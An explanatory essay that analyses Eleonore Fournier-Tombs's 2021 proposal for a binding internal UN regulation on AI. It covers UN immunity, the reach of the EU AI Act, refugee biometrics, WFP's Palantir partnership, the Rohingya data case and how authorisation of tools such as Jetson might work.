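# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs's proposal for an internal United Nations regulation on artificial intelligence

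## The proposal and the legal gap behind it

In 2021, the data scientist Eleonore Fournier-Tombs proposed that the United Nations adopt binding rules for its own use of artificial intelligence (AI), because laws such as the European Union's do not apply to it. An internal regulation of this kind governs the conduct of the international organisation that makes it, rather than that of states or companies. Fournier-Tombs made the case in an article in the journal Big Data & Society, *Towards a United Nations Internal Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in a shorter essay for general readers, *The UN needs to start regulating the 'Wild West' of artificial intelligence* (2021). The account below is based on the article's abstract and the essay.

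Fournier-Tombs's essay appeared before the journal article. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published the essay on 31 May 2021, about six weeks after the European Commission proposed what became the EU AI Act. The Next Web republished it on 3 June as *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI* (2021). The library record dates the journal article to July 2021, but Rogers dated it to 30 August in *A Technological Threat to Human Rights*, a law journal post that discussed the proposal later that year. July is probably the nominal date of the journal's issue.

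At the time, Fournier-Tombs was an adjunct professor at the University of Ottawa and a senior consultant to the World Bank. For her doctorate in Geneva, she had developed a machine-learning method for measuring the quality of political debate online. *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, a career summary from the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), says she then worked from 2018 to 2020 at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. She had therefore built models inside the UN before she proposed regulating them. She later returned to the UN to head a programme at UNU-CPR and serve as research lead for the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Since January 2026 she has been chief AI officer of New York State, as Quinlan reported in *New York State replaces AI chief, names new chief digital officer* (2026).

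In the abstract, Fournier-Tombs gave three reasons for a regulation. The first was that the UN was using more and more AI, including for some activities that the European Commission considered high-risk. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system is one whose use can seriously affect people's safety or rights and which must meet set requirements before use. In the essay, she wrote that the UN was already using AI for three such activities: biometric identification (recognising people by fingerprints, iris or face), deciding who is eligible for public assistance, and dispatching emergency services.

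The claim about growth has held up well. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a yearly survey by the UN's telecommunications agency, lists 729 AI projects, up from 406 a year earlier. Part of the rise may come from better counting, because six of the 53 contributing UN bodies were reporting for the first time. The survey covers AI projects of every kind, so the total doesn't show how many are high-risk.

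Her second reason was that rules would give developers "clear pathways for authorisation", and that a system that had passed through them would be easier to trust. Lastly, she argued that a regulation would build on the UN's existing work on AI ethics and could set a precedent for countries. She compared this to the Brussels Effect, in which EU rules spread to places where the EU has no power to impose them.

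All of this presupposes that no existing law already does the job.

### Immunity and the EU AI Act

The UN's privileges and immunities are the treaty protections that keep it out of reach of national courts and regulators. Their main source is the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) approved in February of that year and proposed to every member state. Section 1 makes the UN a legal person, able to sign contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. Section 2 makes the UN and its property and assets, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", immune from every form of legal process unless the UN has expressly waived immunity in a particular case. The stated purpose is independence. The UN could hardly work in a country whose courts could seize its funds or halt its operations.

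A separate convention does the same for the specialized agencies. These are legally distinct organisations, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, that work with the UN under agreements. The convention's standard clauses, which the Union of International Associations reprints in its *International Associations Statutes Series*, use nearly the same words to give each agency its own legal personality and immunity.

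Fournier-Tombs started her essay from the EU proposal rather than these treaties, and wrote that, as a notable exception, it "does not apply to international organizations like the United Nations". That description is too broad. Article 2(4) of the Commission's draft, which a Council working paper reprints under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), excluded international organisations only where they used AI under international agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. The exclusion would cover a police database that an international body shares with European forces, but not food aid or refugee registration.

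The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the same structure. Its current wording, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*, widens the exclusion slightly to cover "international cooperation" as well as formal agreements. It also adds a condition that the organisation provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change this one.

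The wording of Article 2(4) implies that the Act covers some international organisations. It refers to organisations "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 covers, among others, any deployer (a body that uses an AI system) with an establishment in the EU. The World Food Programme has its headquarters in Rome, and UNESCO is based in Paris. If the Rome office used a high-risk system to decide who receives food, Article 2(4) would not exempt that system. More UN systems fall outside the Act because of where they are built and used than because of Article 2(4). A model that UN staff build in Geneva or New York and use only in Somalia has no link to the EU market, and it would fall outside the Act even if a private company ran it.

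Immunity leaves a wide gap in any case. Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act through orders and fines, backed by the courts. These are all forms of legal process, from which the UN is immune wherever its offices are. Immunity from legal process is different from exemption from the law, so a UN body in Rome arguably has duties under the Act, but nobody can make it perform them. The distinction makes no practical difference to a refugee whom a faulty system has turned away.

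Fournier-Tombs gave the better explanation in her next sentence, where she wrote that the EU has no jurisdiction over the UN, "which is governed by international law". The correction strengthens her proposal. If European legislators had chosen to leave out international organisations, they could close the gap by amendment. But the obstacle is a treaty protection, which no rewording of Article 2 would remove. Waiver is a poor substitute because the Convention provides for it case by case, so the remaining option is the UN's own rules.

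The gap is narrower for systems that the UN buys. Immunity belongs to the organisation, and a company that sells AI in the EU must meet the Act's duties on providers even if it also sells to the UN. A UN agency that buys the same product therefore gets some of this protection. It gets none for systems that its own staff develop, and the Act's duties on users remain unenforceable against it. Even inside the EU, the high-risk duties for uses such as biometrics and public benefits will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the 2026 amendment postponed them.

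### The peer review framework

Fournier-Tombs acknowledged that the UN had guidance on AI in 2021, but she objected that guidance "without legal backing" amounts to best practice "with no means of enforcement". Her example was a peer review framework from OCHA, produced by the centre where she had worked.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) sets out how the peer review was to work. It covers predictive models that forecast droughts, epidemics or movements of people so that aid can arrive early. An organisation that has built such a model, or plans to act on one, asks the centre for a review. The centre holds a call within seven days to find out what the model predicts, what action will depend on it, and whether the code and data are available. Three outside experts then examine the model. The technical reviewer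 checks the data, assumptions and code, and reruns the model where possible. Another reviewer assesses whether the output is useful to people running an aid operation, including how often it is updated, whether funding is tied to it, and whether anyone on the ground can act on it.

The ethical reviewer fills in a matrix. Its rows are the parties with a stake in the model, including the affected population, the host government and the donors. Its columns are the ways the model could go wrong, such as bias, a false positive (a predicted crisis that never comes) or a false negative (a crisis the model misses). In each cell, the reviewer rates how bad the consequence would be for that party. The whole review takes one to two months.

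This is a more serious exercise than the essay suggests when it briefly describes it as a method for overseeing "technical development and implementation". Fournier-Tombs was right about enforcement, though. A review happens only if the client asks for one. The centre sends the findings to the client privately, and the client decides whether anyone else sees them. Nothing in the procedure stops an organisation from using a model that the reviewers thought dangerous, or from never submitting it.

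Review remained voluntary in later versions of the framework. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics*, from March 2020, added standard templates and a step-by-step guide for the ethical review, after trials with the Danish Refugee Council and a data team of the Dutch Red Cross. It also simplified the process, in part to "incentivize model submissions". Poirier's conference paper, *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, describes the framework as offering "advisory support".

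The framework did stay in use. UN OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) reports on a review, carried out under the framework, of a rule for releasing aid when seasonal forecasts show too little rain. The model behind that rule came from the centre's own predictive analytics team, which, under the 2019 draft, also supplies the moderator of each review. Outside reviewers reduce the conflict of interest but do not make the oversight independent.

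The voluntary design has some merit. An organisation may show reviewers an unfinished model more readily if it controls what happens to their verdict, and the clients included charities over which the UN has no authority. The framework was also never meant for the biometric databases that made up much of Fournier-Tombs's case. The greater obstacle to a compulsory version would have been that OCHA cannot give orders to the rest of the UN.

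### Who could bind whom

"The United Nations" can mean one organisation or, loosely, the several dozen that make up the UN system. The system consists of the Secretariat, which the Secretary-General runs, and the funds, programmes and specialized agencies. Many of these have their own governing bodies and rules, and no single office makes rules for the whole system.

The United Nations' *Procedures for the Promulgation of Administrative Issuances* (1997) allowed only two instruments to establish rules of general application within the Secretariat: the Secretary-General's bulletin and, below it, the administrative instruction. The bulletin that replaced it, the United Nations' *Modalités de promulgation des textes administratifs* (2009) in its French version, keeps this restriction. An ethics guide or a peer review framework therefore creates no general rule for Secretariat staff until one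 of these instruments puts it into force, which gives Fournier-Tombs's complaint about "legal backing" a precise meaning in UN law.

The Secretary-General could regulate AI in the Secretariat through a bulletin, and has already used bulletins for comparable subjects. The United Nations' official list, *Secretary-General’s Bulletins (SGBs)*, includes a data protection and privacy policy from March 2024. None of the listed bulletins from 2018 to 2024 deals with AI. The title of the data protection policy also shows the limit of the instrument, since the policy is only "for the Secretariat of the United Nations".

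Funds and programmes such as UNICEF and the refugee agency UNHCR are legally part of the UN, but they have separate administrations, and a bulletin does not bind them by default. The specialized agencies are more independent. WHO answers to the World Health Assembly and UNESCO to its General Conference, and the Secretary-General cannot make rules for their staff. The agencies write their own rules, such as WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025), which covers its staff and contractors.

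The essay's examples fall on both sides of this division. The Centre for Humanitarian Data and Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's data laboratory, belong to the Secretariat, and both work largely on forecasting and analysis. The biometric systems that worried Fournier-Tombs belong to UNHCR and the World Food Programme. A bulletin alone would therefore apply to the two data offices but not to the agencies' fingerprint databases.

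A regulation from the General Assembly could cover more of the UN than one from the Secretary-General, because the Assembly can instruct the funds and programmes. Under the UN Charter, however, it can only make recommendations to the specialized agencies. The heads of all these organisations can agree on a common text in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), but each must then bring it into force in their own organisation. In practice, a single "UN regulation" would be a bulletin for the Secretariat plus matching decisions by the other organisations, any of which could be delayed, weakened or never made.

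Neither the abstract nor the essay addresses this difficulty. In the abstract, Fournier-Tombs wrote of "the organisation" in the singular. In the essay, she expected "agencies or research labs" to work within one regulated system, so she clearly wanted a rule that reached beyond the Secretariat. She did not say which body would issue it or through what instrument. Rogers went further and asked that the regulation cover every UN suborganisation. Rogers considered a Security Council resolution and a treaty as ways to bind states, but offered no equivalent for the UN's own agencies.

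## Risks in the UN's own uses of AI

In the essay that The Next Web republished, Fournier-Tombs pointed to three projects at two agencies. UNHCR had a biometric database with records of 7.1 million refugees. The World Food Programme (WFP) had used biometric identification to distribute aid, and drew criticism in 2019 for doing so in Yemen. That year it also signed a US$45 million deal with Palantir, an American data analytics company. The projects carry different risks and involve very different amounts of AI.

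### Biometric registration

When UNHCR registers refugees, it can record their names, family members and places of origin, along with fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Software converts each scan into a string of numbers that it can compare with others. The agency can then search the whole database to see whether a newcomer has registered before (identification). It can also check that someone collecting aid matches the record they claim as theirs (verification).

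Neither step measures how much help anyone needs, but a refugee without a valid record may get nothing. A family can therefore lose its food if a scan fails, for example because years of manual work have worn down someone's fingerprints until a scanner cannot read them.

In Yemen, WFP wanted biometric registration to stop people from diverting food or collecting it under false names. The Houthi movement, which controlled the capital, objected to WFP's control of the data. WFP suspended part of its food aid in June 2019 and resumed it after the two sides reached an agreement in August. WFP defended the suspension by arguing that diversion was already taking food from hungry people. But the suspension also deprived hungry people of food while it lasted, and they had no say in the dispute.

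### The Palantir deal

The Palantir deal was mainly about supply chains. WFP announced that it would use Palantir's Foundry software to combine data from across the organisation on buying, moving and distributing food. An earlier pilot with Palantir had supported Optimus, a WFP tool that compares foods by nutritional value, source, delivery time and cost. WFP says that small changes of commodity or supplier in Iraq helped cut the cost of a food basket by more than 10 percent. The software therefore informs decisions about what to buy, where to buy it and how to deliver it.

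Fournier-Tombs described a contract worth US$45 million, but WFP probably did not pay that sum. *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), an open letter to WFP from the Global Digital Justice Forum, describes a "pro bono" agreement with a reported value of about $45 million. It lists only $2.5 million in related support that WFP contracted from Palantir between 2017 and 2024.

WFP and its critics have disagreed from the start about what data the software receives. In Domaining Africa's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises privacy concerns*, WFP's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said that the data would include records of distributions to beneficiaries but no personally identifying information. Within days, Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re: Palantir Agreement* (2019) replied that metadata can identify people even without names. For example, a record of a family of nine collecting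 rations in a small village on a given day may identify that family to anyone who holds a second list.

WFP still says that no beneficiary data passes through the Palantir software, an assurance that Jean-Martin Bauer, who heads its food security analysis, gave to a UN committee. In its letter, the Global Digital Justice Forum counters this with research by the group Tech for Bad on DOTS, a platform WFP built on Palantir's Foundry. Tech for Bad found that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the applications it uses with its beneficiary register, for "data reconciliation". Both accounts could be true if DOTS receives only totals, and Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the beneficiary data as "in aggregate form". Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the contract.

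### How well these uses fit the EU's list

The three high-risk activities that Fournier-Tombs attributed to the UN match the EU's list less closely than she suggested.

The Act covers "remote" biometric identification, which the adopted text defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. An example is a camera that picks a face out of a crowd. A refugee who puts a finger on a scanner at a registration desk is actively involved, and the Act expressly excludes systems that only verify that people are who they say they are. The adopted Act also has a category for identifying people in migration and asylum, which comes closer to UNHCR's work, but that category refers to public authorities and was not in the draft that Fournier-Tombs was discussing.

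A biometric database may also contain little AI. Computers have matched fingerprints for decades, and some programs compare ridge patterns using fixed rules written by engineers. Such a system may not count as AI under the Act, however sensitive its data. Face recognition more clearly counts as AI because it now relies on neural networks that learn from very large sets of photographs.

The category that fits best is public assistance, which covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. An agency that hands out food rations does much the same work as a welfare office, although EU law might not treat it as a public authority. A register that stores decisions made by staff is outside the category, while a model that picks which recipients to remove would fit it almost exactly.

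The match between the EU's high-risk categories and the UN's uses of AI is weakest for emergency dispatch. That category is meant for systems that send out ambulances, firefighters and police. The UN's forecasting models, such as the one UNHCR built for displacement in Somalia, predict events weeks or months ahead and help agencies place money, food or staff. Fournier-Tombs named no UN system that dispatches emergency services. The Palantir deal, as WFP described it, is not on the EU's list, because choosing a cheaper food supplier is not a high-risk use. A UN regulation that copied the EU's categories unchanged would therefore miss much of what worried her.

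### Consent and the Rohingya data

The human rights risks of these systems are loss of privacy, collection of data without real consent, discrimination and wrongful refusal of aid. About two weeks after the essay appeared, Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) documented a case involving several of these risks, in which UNHCR collected data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and the Bangladeshi government then passed it to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled.

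UNHCR and Bangladesh began a joint registration of refugees in June 2018. They recorded family details, places of origin, relatives overseas, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Bangladesh then gave refugees over 12 a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data on each person, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. Myanmar reportedly agreed to take about 42,000. UNHCR said it had no role in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that the data in the lists from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration, in non-digital forms such as images of thumbprints.

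Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, along with 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers. Twenty-three of the refugees said they had believed they were giving their data only for a headcount and to get the card. One of them, who could read English, noticed after leaving the centre that staff had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar on his English-only receipt, although nobody had asked him. The only refugee who remembered being asked said he felt he could not refuse because he needed the card. Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 hid in other camps. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to go back.

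UNHCR denied wrongdoing. According to UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff counselled refugees in their own languages, asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. Families who refused could still register and receive the same services. The agency told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing, but acknowledged that a fuller explanation might have helped some of them. It did not say how many had refused.

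The interviews cannot show how common these experiences were, because the 24 people interviewed are a tiny share of more than 800,000 and most of them were on the lists of those cleared to return. Other parts of the finding do not depend on anyone's memory. Human Rights Watch saw the English-only receipt. UNHCR's own policy required a data protection impact assessment before an agreement of this kind, and the agency admitted that it had done several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" impact assessment.

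Nothing in the Rohingya case required AI, so a regulation that covered only AI would not have applied to it. UNHCR already had a rule that should have prevented what happened, but a former senior official told Human Rights Watch that the agency had no procedures to enforce it. Fournier-Tombs made the same complaint about the UN's guidance on AI, and the case suggests that even an internal rule achieves little unless someone checks that staff follow it.

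Some refugees have since also lost aid after refusing to give biometric data. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) describes 300 to 400 families in two camps who lost food aid, cooking fuel and access to clinics. "They said it was optional, then they took away our food," Afzol Mia, one of the refugees, said in The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025). UNHCR replied in Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list* that registration remained open to them, and that shrinking budgets made it critical to prevent aid from being diverted. UNHCR now warns refugees in Bangladesh, in its *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, that refusing to let it process their data may end their registration and their aid. Agreement on those terms can hardly be called free consent,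 even if UNHCR can argue that it needs the data.

Agencies can also lose data that they never meant to share. On 14 May 2026, intruders broke into an app through which people in Gaza registered for WFP aid, exposing information on about 600,000 households. Antoniuk reported in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that the data included names, identification numbers, phone numbers and neighbourhoods. WFP shut the platform down while it investigated. The journalists Goldberg and Loy wrote that the breach may be the largest known of data on aid recipients.

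### Impartiality

Impartiality is the humanitarian principle that aid should be given according to need alone. OCHA's definition, quoted in *AI for humanitarian action* (2021), rules out distinctions by nationality, race, gender, religious belief, class or political opinion. An agency could protect everyone's privacy and still breach this principle if its software worked worse for some groups than for others. It could also do so if people came to see it as serving one government, because those who distrust an agency may stay away from its distributions even when they need aid. Taking sides is strictly a breach of neutrality, a separate principle.

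This concern applies to Palantir because of its other customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had signed a $30 million contract that year with the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, for a system to track people who choose to leave the country and to help decide whom to target. Privacy International objected in *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* that Palantir is close to a state that is a party to many of the conflicts in which WFP works. Fournier-Tombs mentioned Palantir's immigration work and the human rights concerns about the company, but did not make this argument about neutrality.

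The Global Digital Justice Forum concedes that there is no proof that anyone has used WFP's data to restrict civilians' access to food. Its evidence that WFP is growing more dependent on Palantir is stronger. The letter quotes a leaked audit of August 2025 in which WFP's inspector general rated the partnership's privacy and risk-management failures "high priority" and found no "clearly defined exit strategy". The letter says that WFP renewed the partnership for five years in July 2026, although Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*, described the agency in August as still preparing to do so. Leaving would also have a financial cost, since WFP credits organisations like Palantir with savings large enough to feed another 2 million people for a year.

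Governments can also press agencies for data, since an agency needs a government's cooperation to work in its territory. Bangladesh asked UNHCR to take part in the 2018 registration. More Bangladeshi bodies, including the foreign ministry, the passport department and the Election Commission, are due to get access to refugee data in 2026, according to UNHCR's *Privacy Notice*. UNHCR says that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar, and that UNHCR itself does not share biometric data with Myanmar. But in the earlier case it was Bangladesh that sent the lists, so refugees' protection depends on Bangladesh keeping its promise.

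Software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. WFP's stated aims for the Palantir partnership included flagging "potential misuse" of aid, and in 2019 the signatories of the letter from Responsible Data warned that the algorithms might carry hidden biases. They assumed that Palantir would reuse models from its work for other clients, and expected such models to be unreliable for very diverse populations. Researchers had already measured bias in other software. In *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that *AI for humanitarian action* cites, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men but reached almost 35 percent for darker-skinned women. Matching a face to a record is a different task, and the technology has improved since. But if an agency refused food after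 a failed match, any remaining gap in accuracy would mean that some groups were wrongly refused food more often than others.

### Newer uses

The agencies in Fournier-Tombs's examples take up little of ITU's 500-page survey, which counted 729 UN projects. About five pages cover WFP and ten cover UNHCR, while more than fifty cover the World Bank. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) describes uses ranging from humanitarian forecasting to automated translation. Many UN projects are still pilots.

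Some newer systems fit the EU's list better than the essay's examples do. WFP's chief data officer, Magan Naidoo, told Smith (2026), in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, that the agency was working with a service that finds people's records from their photographs. The service probably uses face recognition, and it searches many records rather than checking against one. The person may be standing at the counter, in which case the EU would not call it remote identification. Naidoo wants to make the experience smoother and more dignified for people who come for aid, with savings that WFP can spend elsewhere. But WFP already takes the photographs as standard practice, so the people in them may never have agreed to this use.

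WFP has also piloted an AI tool that looks for anomalies in registrations, working with the physics laboratory CERN and a research institute in Luxembourg. WFP planned to extend it across its operations in 2026. If staff use its warnings to decide who stays on the register, the tool clearly falls within the EU's public assistance category. People could then lose their rations by mistake, because large households, shared phone numbers and guessed birth dates can all look like fraud.

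## How the proposed authorisation would work

In the essay that The Next Web republished, Fournier-Tombs described the authorisation procedure in the Commission's 2021 proposal and argued that the UN needed a similar framework, but she did not draft a procedure of her own. Under the Commission's proposal, developers of a high-risk system would have to prepare "a detailed package" before anyone used it, describing the model and its data and explaining how they planned to address accuracy, privacy and discriminatory effects. Authorisation would follow, as it does for "a new drug or car".

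### The EU procedure

A developer first classifies the system. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets no rules for minimal-risk systems like spam filters. For chatbots and other limited-risk systems, it mainly requires disclosure that they are AI. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems.

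Rogers summarised those duties in the 2021 proposal as covering data quality, risk management, cybersecurity, transparency, oversight, monitoring and reporting. They require a developer to check the training data for bias, test the system for errors, keep technical documentation and make sure a person can step in. The adopted Act keeps these duties and also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using most high-risk systems.

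The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reprints the steps for developers who assess their own systems. They verify their quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that they built the system as documented. They can then register and release the system. They must keep monitoring it, and a substantial change requires a new assessment.

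No developer has yet had to do any of this, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses that Fournier-Tombs listed. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline of the law, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

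### Authorisation or self-assessment

The comparison with drugs is misleading because a drug company submits its trial results to a public regulator, which can refuse to let it sell the drug, while most developers of high-risk systems under the Act assess their own work. The provision on conformity assessment, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires self-assessment without any outside body in seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use. Those seven include public assistance and emergency dispatch, two of Fournier-Tombs's three examples. The 2021 draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 43*, already contained this rule. Cars are a closer match in countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own models, but not in Europe, where authorities approve each new model.

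Biometrics is the exception, because developers may assess their own biometric systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the task. Since most of the standards do not exist yet, many biometric systems would need outside assessment if the duties applied today. For systems that asylum authorities or EU institutions will use, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place. A scanner that only confirms a refugee's identity falls outside the category, so these requirements would not apply to it.

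Self-assessment still has some force in the EU because public authorities can demand the documentation and punish violations. The 2021 proposal provided for fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of global revenue. No outside authority has these powers over the UN. If the UN copied only the assessment procedure, most of its developers would approve their own systems and nobody could catch a false statement. An internal regulation would therefore need more outside review than the EU model provides.

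### Jetson as an example

Fournier-Tombs's example of a system that needed certification was Jetson, a tool that UNHCR's innovation team launched in 2017 to predict how many displaced people will arrive in each region of Somalia. According to the Migration Data Portal's *Project Jetson*, field research identified ten main variables behind displacement, such as market prices. The software estimates future arrivals from the relationships it finds between these variables and past arrivals. UN Global Pulse later helped extend the forecast from one month ahead to three, and built an internal dashboard for comparing the models' predictions.

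In 2021, Fournier-Tombs wrote that Jetson did not appear to have been updated since 2019 and seemed unlikely to become part of UNHCR's operations. In January 2026, however, Rebeca Moreno Jiménez, UNHCR's lead data scientist, told Smith that the agency had used AI in Somalia to anticipate the arrival of people fleeing conflict and to guide where it placed staff and resources. Smith does not name Jetson, but the description matches it. Both accounts could be true if staff consulted the forecasts for a time and the project then lapsed. UNHCR's own descriptions suggest limited use. It calls Jetson an "experiment" on its project page, and in a more recent overview it describes the work in Somalia as a pilot that "has looked at" how AI might help analyse displacement.

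Fournier-Tombs did not take Jetson through the steps of an authorisation, so what follows is only an illustration.

The first problem is that a regulation that copied the EU's list would probably not treat Jetson as high-risk. The Act's migration category is for tools that assess or identify individual people, and Jetson only forecasts totals for whole regions. It also does not dispatch ambulances or decide who is eligible for aid. Without a high-risk classification, Jetson would need no authorisation and would receive no certificate. To give it the certificate that Fournier-Tombs had in mind, the UN would have to add its own category, perhaps for forecasts that influence where aid goes.

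If the UN required authorisation for UNHCR's Project Jetson, the project's team would have to document the model and its data. The project's website already lists many of the sources, including UN agencies for climate and food security, and ACLED, an organisation that records political violence. An assessor would also want to know how complete the data is, because records of fighting and counts of arrivals both depend on someone being there to report them.

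The team would then have to show that the forecasts were accurate. The website gives the third version an accuracy of "75% to 99%", and an assessor would ask what that percentage measures. The website also explains two more precise measures. R² shows how closely a model fits past data, with 1 as a perfect fit. The mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and actual arrivals. The mean absolute error is more informative here, because a model can fit past data well and still predict next month badly. How large an error is acceptable depends on the region. A hypothetical average error of 2,000 people might be acceptable in a region that expects 50,000 arrivals, but it would make the forecast useless in one that expects 1,500. A model with a low average error can also fail to predict a sudden surge, which is when a warning would help most.

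In an interview that UNHCR published, the engineer Sofia Kyriazi said that Jetson's results were often "completely off" and that the team had to limit its pilot to one region, Bay. On the project's GitHub page, UNHCR declines to endorse the reliability of any advice based on the predictions. This disclaimer is sensible for an experiment, but an agency could hardly keep it on a tool that it had certified for use in planning aid.

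Forecasts of where people will flee pose a privacy risk even though they contain no names, because they could help an armed group that wants to stop those people. The team would check for discrimination by comparing the model's errors across regions and groups. If few people report violence in a district, the model may predict too few arrivals from it, and the places that receive those people may get too little aid.

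Before clearing the tool, a reviewer would rerun the model on months that the developers had not used to build it. Monitoring would be simpler, because each month's arrivals show how accurate the forecast was. Jetson picks the best algorithm for each coming month. Under the EU's rules, the developers could probably avoid a new assessment at each switch if they had documented the switching in advance. Extending the forecast from one month to three would be a bigger change and might well require a new assessment.

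### Trust and unfinished pilots

Fournier-Tombs expected regulation to help good systems get adopted as well as to block bad ones. Without it, data scientists had to establish each tool's credibility themselves. An aid official who relies on an unfamiliar model and sends supplies to the wrong place is accountable for that decision. If the model had a recognised certificate, the official could cite it to justify using the model, and data scientists would not have to prove the model's credibility to each office separately. She suggested that the lack of a certification system helped explain why many UN tools seemed to have been "developed and later abandoned".

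Sameer Chauhan, who directs the UN's shared computing centre, told Smith that "very few" UN pilots come to fruition. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) 29* (2025), a report on a meeting of UN technology managers, states that "only a handful" of UNHCR's experiments with generative AI reached production.

Missing rules are only part of the explanation. In a survey presented at that meeting, managers named obstacles to a shared AI tool for the whole UN system, including governance, ownership, budgets, technical complexity and incompatible data. The concerns about governance and ownership give Fournier-Tombs some support, but the managers saw the lack of agreement between agencies and the tool's unclear scope as the biggest challenges, and a certificate would solve neither.

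The International Monetary Fund (IMF), a specialized agency, is better evidence for her argument. It tracks more than 160 possible uses of AI and has a formal process for assessing their risks. Software sorts the proposals, and specialist groups review them in detail. The IMF's managers presented this kind of governance as essential to using AI more widely. But the IMF set up its process without a UN-wide regulation, and it has a dedicated team of data scientists and economists that a small aid agency could not afford.

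Jetson's problems seem to have had more to do with data and usefulness. The team struggled to find a model that worked, and UN Global Pulse found that collecting and cleaning the data took a lot of time. Certification would have made these weaknesses clearer, but it would not have provided better data or the money to collect it.

Another UN forecasting tool went into operation without the kind of certification that Fournier-Tombs proposed. UN News (2026) reported that WFP launched HungerMap Live in January 2020 to monitor food security in more than 90 countries, and added predictive features in April 2026. According to DevelopmentAid's *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families*, WFP's tools guided aid to malnourished children in Burhakaba, a district in the same region as Jetson's pilot. This one success is weak evidence about the tools that officials were afraid to use,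 but it shows that a useful system can go into operation without certification.

A high failure rate is not necessarily bad, because agencies run pilots partly to find out what does not work, and some of the abandoned tools were probably not worth keeping.

### Questions the proposal leaves open

Fournier-Tombs does not specify in the abstract or the essay who would grant authorisation, writing only of "a regulated system with built-in accountability". If each agency authorised its own systems, the same people might build and approve them. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Rebeca Moreno Jimenez*, UNHCR's lead data scientist oversees AI projects from incubation to deployment and also assesses their ethics, safety and effects on human rights. Such an assessment is not independent, though combining the roles may be practical in a small team.

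The EU's arrangement for its own institutions is a more useful model. These institutions have to follow the AI Act, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent EU authority, oversees their AI. The Supervisor also acts as the notified body when their biometric systems need outside assessment. The UN could create a similar office, although each specialized agency would have to accept its authority.

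The 2021 texts do not mention appeals. A developer whose model failed the assessment could presumably ask for a second review. A refugee who lost food aid because of an approved model would need a remedy more, because the UN is immune from lawsuits. If the refugee had no way to complain, authorisation could make their position worse, because the agency could cite the certificate as evidence that its system worked.

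It is also unclear what would happen to an agency that broke the rules. A fine on WFP would take money that donors had given for food. It would make more sense to order the agency to switch the system off, publish the violation or discipline the manager responsible. The UN could also refuse to buy systems that had not passed. More than 24 agencies already work together on technology purchases, according to the UN Chief Executives Board, though their aim is better prices and service.

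Small agencies would struggle with the cost. The EU lets very small companies use a simplified form of quality management, and the 2026 amendment extended this to all small and medium-sized ones. The UN could make similar allowances, but a small agency's mistakes can harm refugees as badly as a large agency's. A shared team of assessors would be cheaper, but agencies would have to pay for it, and they have been slow to fund other shared services. The UN's common platform for open-source software needs money from at least ten organisations, and only two had completed agreements by the October 2025 meeting.

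### Influence beyond the UN

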